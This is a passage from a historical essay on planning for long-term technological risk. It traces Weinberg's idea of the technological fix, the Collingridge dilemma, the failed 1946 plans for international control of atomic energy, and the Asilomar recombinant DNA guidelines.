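# Planning for long-term technological risk and the role of technical fixes

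## Foresight, expected catastrophe and the technical fix

Planning for long-term technological risk means trying to limit harm that a technology may do years or decades after people begin to build it. Governments and scientists have tried to do this for nuclear weapons and nuclear waste, genetically engineered organisms, chemicals that destroy ozone, faults in old computer code and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Planners act before most of the evidence is available, and they have to judge how the danger will develop, how permanent the damage could be, and whether an invention could remove the problem altogether.

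In 1965 Alvin Weinberg, a reactor physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, began writing to colleagues about the "cheap technological fix". A technological fix, or technical fix, is a technology that people use to solve a social or political problem with little change in their behaviour or institutions. Some planners have wanted a decisive technical solution, meaning a fix that ends a danger for good. People easily mistake evidence that a technology reduces a danger for evidence that it will end the danger.

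### Weinberg's proposal

Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, uses Weinberg's letters to trace the idea to a riot. In August 1965, harsh police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of unrest in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Two days after it ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's assistant for science and technology and suggested air conditioners for slum dwellings, because riots seemed to break out in the hottest weather. He soon estimated that the scheme would cost $40 million for about 150,000 homes. In another letter he admitted that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless", but thought it might just work. He wanted to reduce rioting for long enough to let deeper social changes take hold.

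Weinberg presented the idea of the technical fix publicly in a lecture in April 1966 and a speech that June. Seven periodicals reprinted the speech over the following year. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) defined a fix as something that would either eliminate a social problem without requiring individuals to change their attitudes, or "so alter the problem as to make its resolution more feasible". The second condition is far easier to meet than the first, and Weinberg moved between them.

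Weinberg's first argument for engineering was that it needs far fewer people to agree than social reform does. In his account, a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms the rest, so a reformer must persuade them one by one to give up something they want now for a later benefit. Organising the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, was simple by comparison once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. In the April lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) added that each engineer had to decide only once whether to work on the bomb.

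Engineers can also tell when they have succeeded. A hydrogen bomb either explodes or fails to, but nobody can say when a city has had enough renewal. Even the nuclear-powered aeroplane, on which the United States spent about a billion dollars, clearly proved too difficult to be worth pursuing. Weinberg doubted that anyone would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to relieve it. A neat solution usefully draws attention to the problem it fits, but planners can then neglect a worse problem for which they have no tool.

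The argument relied mostly on three examples. One was the intrauterine device, which needs a woman's consent once, whereas the contraceptive pill depends on her motivation every day. According to the April lecture, India was supplying five million of the devices a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. In Johnston's view, the device also gave medical authorities more say and its users less, and Weinberg's fixes may work best when they shift power in that direction.

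Weinberg nominated the hydrogen bomb as the technical fix for war and credited Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the bomb. Centuries of moral teaching had not made people peaceful. The bomb did not change their motives, but it made acting on them more dangerous, because a leader who ordered an attack would have perhaps a 50 per cent chance of being killed as a result.

He proposed nuclear desalination as a fix for water shortage. Distilling a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of work, which would cost about half a cent at the 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour he expected from very large reactors. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for that much water, which left about 19 cents to cover the stills, the pipes, the running costs and the energy that any real plant wastes. He had "little doubt" that huge plants would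 appear on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and he thought water cheap enough for farming would follow.

The half-cent came from thermodynamics, and the 19 cents was an allowance for equipment that nobody had yet built on that scale. Weinberg later promoted whole industrial complexes around such reactors, with irrigation and fertiliser plants attached. Johnston records that the Johnson administration did not pursue them, though the Soviet Union, Japan and India did build small nuclear desalting plants. Weinberg later recalled that he had regarded nuclear power as "a magical panacea", though he came to describe it as a "Faustian bargain".

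In public, Weinberg acknowledged that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning stable only until something disturbs them enough, and that they often replace one social problem with another. His main example was the peace that rested on the hydrogen bomb. It was fragile in the short run because whoever struck first still had a great advantage, and in the long run because poor nations would not accept their position forever. He proposed two more fixes as remedies, civil defence and desalination. Yet he granted that technology would "never replace social engineering", and claimed mainly that it would "buy time". He went further in his private letters, asking in one whether a cheap fix might exist for every social problem, which would make social science obsolete.

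Others had similar ideas before him. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) begins with Howard Scott, who led the American technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run society. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling from crowded platforms despite laws, policing and public warnings, until engineers built cars without platforms. The recent version of the idea is called "solutionism", a term the critic Evgeny Morozov applied to Silicon Valley's habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers.

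### When a fix is likely to work

Weinberg looked for a general method of identifying problems that engineers could solve, but never produced one. In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University published three rules for identifying such problems in *Nature*. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains the rules by contrasting vaccination with the teaching of reading. Both matter greatly to society, and researchers have studied both at length, but only vaccination has made dramatic progress.

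The first rule is that the technology must itself contain most of the causal link between problem and solution. A vaccine meets this rule because it acts on nearly all the variables that decide whether a child catches the disease. It therefore works even in a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional". Reading instruction has no comparable technology. Expert knowledge about reading has to be applied through training, incentives and school organisation, and problems with any of these can weaken the results.

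Sarewitz and Nelson also require that people be able to judge the effects by criteria that few would dispute. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the example of polio. The United States had almost 58,000 cases in one year of the early 1950s and none in 2000. Figures like these let doctors, parents, insurers and school districts act together without sharing a philosophy. In the teaching of reading, by contrast, no method has stayed dominant, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that results had improved even over a century. Pielke adds that a successful vaccine removes the disease from view, so a generation that has never seen polio must take the benefit on trust.

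The remaining rule is that research spending is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had such a core for more than two centuries, and even the quickly developed Covid-19 vaccines drew on decades of work on messenger RNA. Sarewitz advised that when a problem does not satisfy these rules, governments should present their research as exploration, with a significant chance of failure and success possible only in the long term.

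Weinberg's own examples fare unevenly here. Air conditioners fail because heat was at most a small part of why people rioted. Desalination does better because it supplies the fresh water a dry city lacks, and anyone can check the price per gallon. The hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. If a large war does not occur, the reason may be deterrence, luck or something else, and there is no agreed way to tell which. Much long-term planning presents the same difficulty. Vaccines earned their reputation against diseases that came back every year, but long-term planning often concerns events that have never happened, so nobody can compare cases before and after.

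### Symptoms, causes and who pays

Critics object that technical fixes treat symptoms and shift the harm elsewhere. UIA's *Simplistic technical solutions to complex environmental problems* quotes Scott, a critic writing in 2011, who says fixes tend to "transform, relocate, or delay the problem". Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* gives the example of water filters that contain nanoparticles. They can give poor communities cheap clean water, but when people throw the filters away, the particles may escape and make the waste far more toxic. This can harm people who never drank the water. Johnston says designers most easily overlook marginal groups, future generations, other species and distant environments.

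Johnston recounts how the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer challenged Weinberg on this point in the 1970s. They accepted technical fixes such as safer cars and polio vaccine, which serve values that most people already hold. They argued that poverty was different because it depends on people's relative position and their expectations, and extra production does not settle either. The philosopher Arne Naess thought that fixes seem reasonable only because someone has first defined the problem narrowly, usually in a way that protects existing habits. In *Emerging technologies and risk*, Szerszynski finds the same narrowing in food policy, where governments respond to hunger with higher-yielding crops even though part of the cause is the loss of local farming knowledge and viable local farms.

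Weinberg answered that social reforms have side effects too, and that they have gone wrong more often than fixes have because they reach the heart of the matter. He offered no count to support this. A better defence compares the fix with what would happen without it. Weinberg borrowed a case from Ralph Nader, the campaigner for car safety, who argued that a safer car would cut road deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to make people drive well. Pielke asks his readers to imagine the Covid pandemic with lockdowns, masks and distancing as the only tools. Sarewitz and Nelson, whom he quotes, wrote that a good fix offers "technical resolution" and no "moral absolution", and they hold that it helps because people can go on disagreeing about values while they use it.

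A partial remedy now may well be better than a reform that never comes. This argument is strong where people have tried the reform and failed, and where the fix's side effects can be repaired later. It is weaker if the reform was achievable and the fix replaced it. Fixes also involve politics. Weinberg acknowledged that putting one into effect "requires a positive social action". Richard Meier, a planner who had promoted technical answers to social problems a decade before Weinberg, criticised the nuclear-industrial complexes on that ground. Meier said earlier schemes of the kind had been "dismal failures" because their designers ignored customs, laws, schooling and management.

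### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 the difficulty of deciding early whether a technology needs control. While a technology is young, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, frames this as a logical dilemma, a choice from a limited set of options that all lead to bad outcomes.

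The car is a standard example, also used in USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology*. Americans had registered about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 by 1910. A government in 1900 could have dictated how engines and streets were designed at little cost, but it had no smog or casualty figures to study. In 1966, the aerospace engineer Kurt Hohenemser, whose article followed Weinberg's in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted fifty thousand deaths and two million injuries a year in the United States, as well as congestion and air pollution. By then, Americans had arranged their cities and working lives around driving.

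The dilemma describes a tendency that societies have often overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, observes that a new machine may cause harm through a familiar mechanism. Chemists who understand combustion, for example, can predict much of what a novel engine will emit. Regulators have usually lagged behind and then caught up, as they did with car pollution after industry had put millions of dirty cars on the road. The article cautions that this works only if the environment can tolerate the delay. Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies whose mistakes people can correct.

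### Terms for judging a plan

Foresight is the ability to identify a danger, its timing and a useful response before experience reveals them. A planner may get some of these right and others wrong. Weinberg foresaw water shortages and had a response in mind, but misjudged when the large coastal plants would be built. Sometimes planners cannot foresee even the danger. Szerszynski remarks that when industry introduced CFCs, the refrigerant gases that turned out to destroy ozone, scientists could not be confident that they had identified every way the chemicals might do harm.

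An apocalyptic expectation is the belief that a near, total and irreversible catastrophe will come unless people do something exceptional. The term applies whether or not the belief is true, and the fear may have been reasonable even if the catastrophe never comes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* contrasts the "cataclysmic expectations" that surrounded nuclear power with its record, in which the worst accident, Chernobyl, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and may shorten the lives of about 4,000 more. The article attributes that record partly to layers of safety equipment and to wide agreement that reactors needed strict control. Fear may have helped make reactors safer, and that safety later made the fear look excessive.

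Feedback is evidence about whether a response works that arrives while people can still change the response. Airlines and reactor operators get it by logging and studying small failures, so they can learn about rare disasters without having to suffer one. In a one-shot problem, the first serious failure is beyond repair, so nobody can learn from it. A rare disaster is not a one-shot problem if smaller or slower failures come first and resemble it closely enough for people to learn from them.

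Lock-in occurs when investments, habits or interests make a choice too difficult to reverse, as with the car. It can affect a remedy as well as the technology that made the remedy necessary, since a large defensive programme also has suppliers, staff and political supporters. Moral hazard occurs when people make less effort to avoid a danger because they expect a remedy. Weinberg thought cigarette filters were obviously easier than persuading smokers to quit, but a smoker who trusts the filter has one less reason to quit. Researchers have tried to measure how strong this effect is in practice for proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

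Someone who expects a one-shot catastrophe has good reason to act early and on a large scale, but knowledge is poorest early on, and large commitments are the hardest to undo if they prove mistaken. A decisive technical solution appeals to them because it seems to make feedback unnecessary. Whether that appeal is sound depends on the particular danger, and three questions help to assess each case. What did the planners foresee about the danger, its timing and the response, taking each separately? Did expecting a catastrophe bring forward useful action, narrow the choice of remedies, or excuse a lack of testing? What did the fix solve, for how long, and what did it leave to others?

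## The atomic bomb and the failed plan for international control, 1933-1946

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany for London in 1933, wrote about nuclear explosives before anyone knew of a reaction that could power them. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on a chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and makes it release more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. By that July, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, he had described the critical mass, the amount of material the reaction needs to sustain itself, and noted that it might explode. The War Office refused to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936, after Szilard told it of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" and of foreign powers that might use them.

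Szilard has a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by the researcher Katja Grace that examined whether this was true. The historian Alex Wellerstein was sceptical. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard had in effect patented the conditional claim that if some reaction took in one neutron and gave out more than one, it could release a great deal of energy. Szilard did not know which reaction might do this, so he planned to bombard one element after another, starting with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Other physicists had good reason to ignore him, since no experiment supported the idea. He did not think a patent would stop the Germans, but he hoped it would bring the idea to British officials who might fund research. They did not fund it.

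In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that his experiments on indium, another candidate for a chain reaction, explained the last anomaly that had encouraged him. He then gave up on the idea and wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus.

### Secrecy and the letter to Roosevelt

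Fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, was the reaction Szilard had lacked, and after five years of thinking about the problem he saw what it meant sooner than almost anyone. A chain reaction required each fission to release more than one neutron on average. Szilard confirmed this with a small experiment and asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the accepted value is about 2.5) and commented that chain reactions seemed possible. Secrecy required the cooperation of every capable laboratory, so his refusal ended the arrangement. That same spring, the German chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant told the German War Office that the new physics would probably yield an explosive of enormous power.

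Szilard and his friends kept trying, and during 1940 they persuaded many leading physicists and journal editors to hold papers back. Wellerstein considers this Szilard's most important achievement, because it created the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. The scientists who began the system expected it to be temporary, but the government took it over and the Army later turned it into military secrecy.

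Szilard also wanted the Allies to move first. He persuaded Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a letter, dated 2 August 1939, saying that Germany might make atomic bombs and that the United States should support work on uranium. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* gives the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Wellerstein doubts this. Roosevelt set up a small committee to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible, and a $40,000 contract put Szilard on a payroll in November 1940. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort.

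The change came from Britain, where scientists judged in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chairman of Roosevelt's committee did not share their report. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and convinced Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, who then took control of the work. Late in 1942 Bush estimated that a bomb would cost $400 million and be ready around the start of 1945, but it cost $2 billion and took until July 1945. Wellerstein suspects the timetable would have been much the same without Szilard's letter.

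Szilard still helped to bring about what he feared. The Nuclear Museum credits him with the lattice design of the first reactor, which ran in Chicago in December 1942, and with helping to trace a boron impurity that spoiled its graphite. Like most of the scientists who joined him, he took part because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He had been right that a bomb was possible and that German physicists would notice. Germany's programme did not get far, but nobody outside Germany could tell, so the obvious response for someone who feared an enemy's bomb was to build one.

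### The Chicago forecast

By 1944 some scientists were concerned that countries other than Germany might build the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating before an arms race started. That September, Bush and the chemist James Conant told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years.

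The most detailed warning came from the project's Chicago laboratory on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee that included Szilard, predicted that a race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". The committee argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Cornering the world's uranium would also fail, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was almost certain to have some. The committee expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even.

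The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955, when the American arsenal was still far larger. The committee predicted the power of the weapons less accurately. It thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful.

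Franck and colleagues did not think a larger arsenal would keep the United States safe, because an enemy who expected to be outgunned would be tempted to strike first and might hide bombs in American cities beforehand. Without an international agreement, the only protection they saw was to scatter industry and population so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The United States never did this and has not suffered such an attack, though that does not prove the committee's reasoning wrong.

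They argued that if the government hoped for international control, it should show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. A country that had used the bomb without warning would struggle to persuade others to trust it. If the government had no such hope, it should keep the bomb secret to delay the arms race and lengthen its lead. They concluded that a surprise attack on a Japanese city would serve neither purpose. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a panel of four project physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee that handled bomb policy decided to use the bomb without warning. Neither the panel nor the committee seriously considered the recommendations on international control.

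### Ownership instead of inspection

After Hiroshima, international control became an official aim. In September 1945 Bush wrote to President Truman that the bomb gave the United States no leverage in negotiations with Moscow. It looked like a gun on the hip, he wrote, but there was "no powder in the gun, for it could not be drawn". In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority and including Oppenheimer and three company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The consultants completed it in about seven weeks.

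They began with uranium, the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only for someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, so the number of places to watch was limited.

Most earlier proposals had been to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check. The consultants started with this approach but unanimously rejected it. A mine, a separation plant or a reactor does much the same work whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. The consultants estimated that a single plant for separating uranium isotopes by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as accounts and meters. Few able scientists would want a job looking for bad faith, and inspectors who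 did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new methods. Countries would also resent the intrusion and, worse, suspect each other of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat too.

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from individual nations. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning either into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, separation plants and large production reactors, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest, including medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and certain power reactors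 under licence.

Under this arrangement, an inspector would not have to decide what a mine was for. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, and its discovery would be a warning. The consultants thought nobody could hide the whole chain of work from ore to bomb, although a single site might escape notice. They also believed that good scientists would join an organisation that built reactors and developed new uses for atomic energy, and that they would notice signs of cheating during their ordinary work.

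A country could still seize the international plants on its soil. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that no country would start with a great advantage if the system collapsed. The plan would therefore protect countries mostly by alerting them to a violation early enough to respond, by whatever means they had.

In much of this, the consultants allowed for change. They wanted arrangements that would hold for a decade or two, and said the line between safe and dangerous would "not stay fixed". They noted that separation plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later made such plants far smaller and easier to hide. The consultants were less perceptive about fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which they said was certainly not possible on earth in the immediate future. The United States tested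 a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered such a bomb, because it uses a fission explosion to set off fusion.

### Denaturing

Safe power reactors needed bomb material as fuel. Under the proposal, the Authority would denature the uranium-235 or plutonium by mixing it with another isotope of the same element, whose nuclei have a different weight. The mixture could still fuel a reactor, but could not make an effective bomb by any method then known. Because isotopes of an element share the same chemistry, ordinary chemical methods could not separate them. The Franck committee had already mentioned the idea and thought a country would need two or three years to develop a way to reverse the process.

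Denaturing was the closest thing in the plan to a technical fix, because it relied partly on the properties of the material instead of on trust in governments. It also made the plan easier to accept. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel. If denaturing worked, national or private owners could therefore have roughly half of atomic power, instead of nearly all of it belonging to the Authority.

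Newspapers and politicians gave denaturing more weight than the consultants had. The government published the consultants' report on 28 March 1946, and within two weeks it had issued a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, two of whom, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped to write the plan. In their statement, printed in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the scientists wrote that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such a plant would need only some months, so they thought it unwise to count on even a year unless one could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. With some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much weaker but would not rule it out. The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but said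 that it could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war.

Zaidi and Dafoe say in a footnote that denaturing is not technically possible, which seems too sweeping. It failed for plutonium because the added isotope only makes a bomb harder to design and less reliable. The United States exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. For uranium, denaturing works about as the twelve scientists said. Most power reactors today burn uranium with only a few per cent of uranium-235, which cannot be made to explode, and a country that wants to make a bomb from it needs an enrichment plant. Control of denatured uranium therefore depended on who owned the enrichment plants, and only a political agreement could settle that.

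### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman's administration had the financier Bernard Baruch present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch had added to the plan a promise of "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement in the consultants' version had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch also returned uranium mining and refining to private industry, which weakened the consultants' simplest warning signal because a private mine would no longer be illegal in itself.

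Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials. Moscow would have had to reveal secret information about its resources, and perhaps the location of future targets, while the United States still had its bombs and had given up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the process partway through and lose little. Baruch was only partly responsible for this weakness. Acheson's committee had already said that the United States need not stop making bombs when the Authority started work, and had left the date for stopping to a later American decision.

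Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of a treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Either proposal required one side to give up its main protection before it could know whether the other would keep its word.

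Baruch spent much of the autumn defending his position on the veto. That position was probably worth little, because if a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been a threat of war, and no UN voting rule could have made that threat stronger or weaker. On 30 December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote amounted to defeat because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

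### Why it failed

It is difficult to see why Stalin would have accepted the consultants' original plan from Acheson when he refused Baruch's version. Both would have required him to let foreign geologists search his territory and to hand his uranium to an international body, when his own bomb programme was well under way. A common explanation for the failure is that Baruch spoiled a good design, and the evidence for this is fairly strong as far as it goes. His demands on the veto and the survey were needless provocations, and his plan was less coherent technically than the one he had received. Some historians suspect that he meant it to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's suggestion that the plan was an "obvious propaganda ploy", although the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* opens by describing it as an early and serious attempt.

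Other accounts focus on the choice the planners thought they faced, between international control and catastrophe. Atomic scientists called their popular book of 1946 *One World or None*. The consultants dismissed treaties backed by inspection alone as hopeless and invited sceptics to name a tolerable alternative to their plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this kind of fear helped make a radical proposal respectable, along with the recent war, the founding of the United Nations and the prestige of the scientists. They describe the plan as far more intrusive than anything in the UN Charter. But anyone who believes a partial agreement is no better than none has no reason to work on one. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on Baruch's failure, suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than limited, targeted enforcement. The later record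 supports this suggestion, but governments agreed to limited measures only after both superpowers had bombs and had given up hope of a monopoly. It is unknown whether they could have agreed to such measures in 1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world. Between February and March 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year American officials had lost whatever hope they had of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. Historians think Gromyko's proposal served much the same purpose, and was perhaps also meant to gain information about the American programme. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI,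 a group that campaigns for limits on AI, puts more weight on the reluctance of any country to surrender sovereignty. Both sides were indeed reluctant. But Wellerstein says support for international control was common even among American military men just after the war, and the quarrel with Moscow explains why that support disappeared within about a year, while reluctance to surrender sovereignty does not.

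This last explanation seems the best of the three, but Zaidi and Dafoe themselves caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The claim that Stalin would have refused every offer therefore rests on weaker evidence than the account of Baruch's mistakes. No one tried Bohr's approach of talking to Moscow before the bomb was used, either. It might well have failed too, since Stalin's spies had already told him about the project.

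The arms race then went much as the Chicago scientists had predicted. The combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Control by smaller steps

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. Five years later governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The agency owns no mines and runs no reactors. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted the agency's inspections, while the five that had already tested them promised to negotiate towards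 disarmament.

None of these measures was meant to end the danger. The hotline was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and the test ban limited fallout and, to some extent, the development of new weapons. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1972, capped some kinds of missile without reducing the arsenals, though ControlAI credits them with preparing the way for treaties that did. Governments could agree to each measure separately, and failure on one did not undo the others.

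Later experience with inspections supports part of what the consultants said in 1946. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to the sites it had declared, while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency discovered the extent of this work only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. The consultants had thought such a repair could not be made quickly enough, but this one came in time because Iraq had not finished its bomb. North Korea used another gap in the system by announcing its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and it tested a weapon in 2006.

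On the other hand, the consultants had called the prospects hopeless if nations kept the dangerous activities for themselves, which nations did. Eighty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Inspection helped keep the number small, as did American alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and pressure from the great powers, but no one has found a good way to determine how much each contributed.

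Countries have found it easier to agree on smaller steps than to keep them in place. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force. In a 2019 lecture, Mian, a physicist at Princeton, described a turn away from restraint and back towards plans for fighting a nuclear war, and argued that arms control had always been a contradictory way to try to end the nuclear threat. His colleague Glaser (2025) said in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of nuclear weapons in the world was rising for the first time since the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and the treaty allowed no further extension.

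## Genetic engineering: the Asilomar rules and the debate on mirror life

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. When they put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copied the foreign gene along with its own each time it divided. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University, Herbert Boyer of the University of California in San Francisco and their colleagues described a method that many laboratories could use.

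The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer gene. Berg postponed the experiment. Other biologists feared that someone would make common bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce a toxin. They had no evidence that such an organism would survive outside a laboratory or make anyone ill, but they could not rule it out. Unlike the bomb, this was a danger that scientists might create by accident during ordinary research.

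### A pause and a conference

Biologists who heard about the new method at a meeting in June 1973 voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The eleven signatories, some of whom were among the people best placed to do this work, included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

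There is no sign that any laboratory broke the moratorium. Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939 had ended when Joliot refused to take part, but Berg's committee asked for a delay of some months, in peacetime, and scientists could keep publishing.

The conference the committee had called for met at Asilomar, on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers limited attendance to people who were doing or considering the research, experts on its hazards, and others whom the session chairmen chose. They did not ask governments to send official representatives.

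The scientists disagreed about how great the risks were, and Watson now opposed any rules. On the third evening, lawyers explained that courts might hold researchers and their universities liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. The next day the participants amended a draft statement and voted on it by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could go ahead under conditions that minimised the risk, and almost everyone accepted that each experiment needed both physical and biological containment. In the published version, *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, the organisers acknowledged that the technique had no practical use yet, but saw "every reason to believe" that it would have one.

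### Grading experiments by guesswork

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Its officials had to grade experiments by guesswork, because no accident had yet shown which ones were dangerous. They assumed that DNA from a close relative of humans was more likely to carry something harmful to humans, such as a dormant virus. They therefore required stricter precautions for genes from monkeys and apes than for genes from birds, and hardly any for genes from bacteria that already exchanged DNA with *E. coli*.

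Physical containment had four levels. At the lowest, P1, workers followed ordinary good laboratory practice. The highest, P4, required airlocks and sealed cabinets like those the US Army had used to study biological weapons. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used K-12, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required one whose weakness had been tested in animals or people. Researchers could partly substitute one kind of containment for the other. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for instance, they needed either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any that would release altered organisms into the environment or give bacteria the genes for a powerful toxin.

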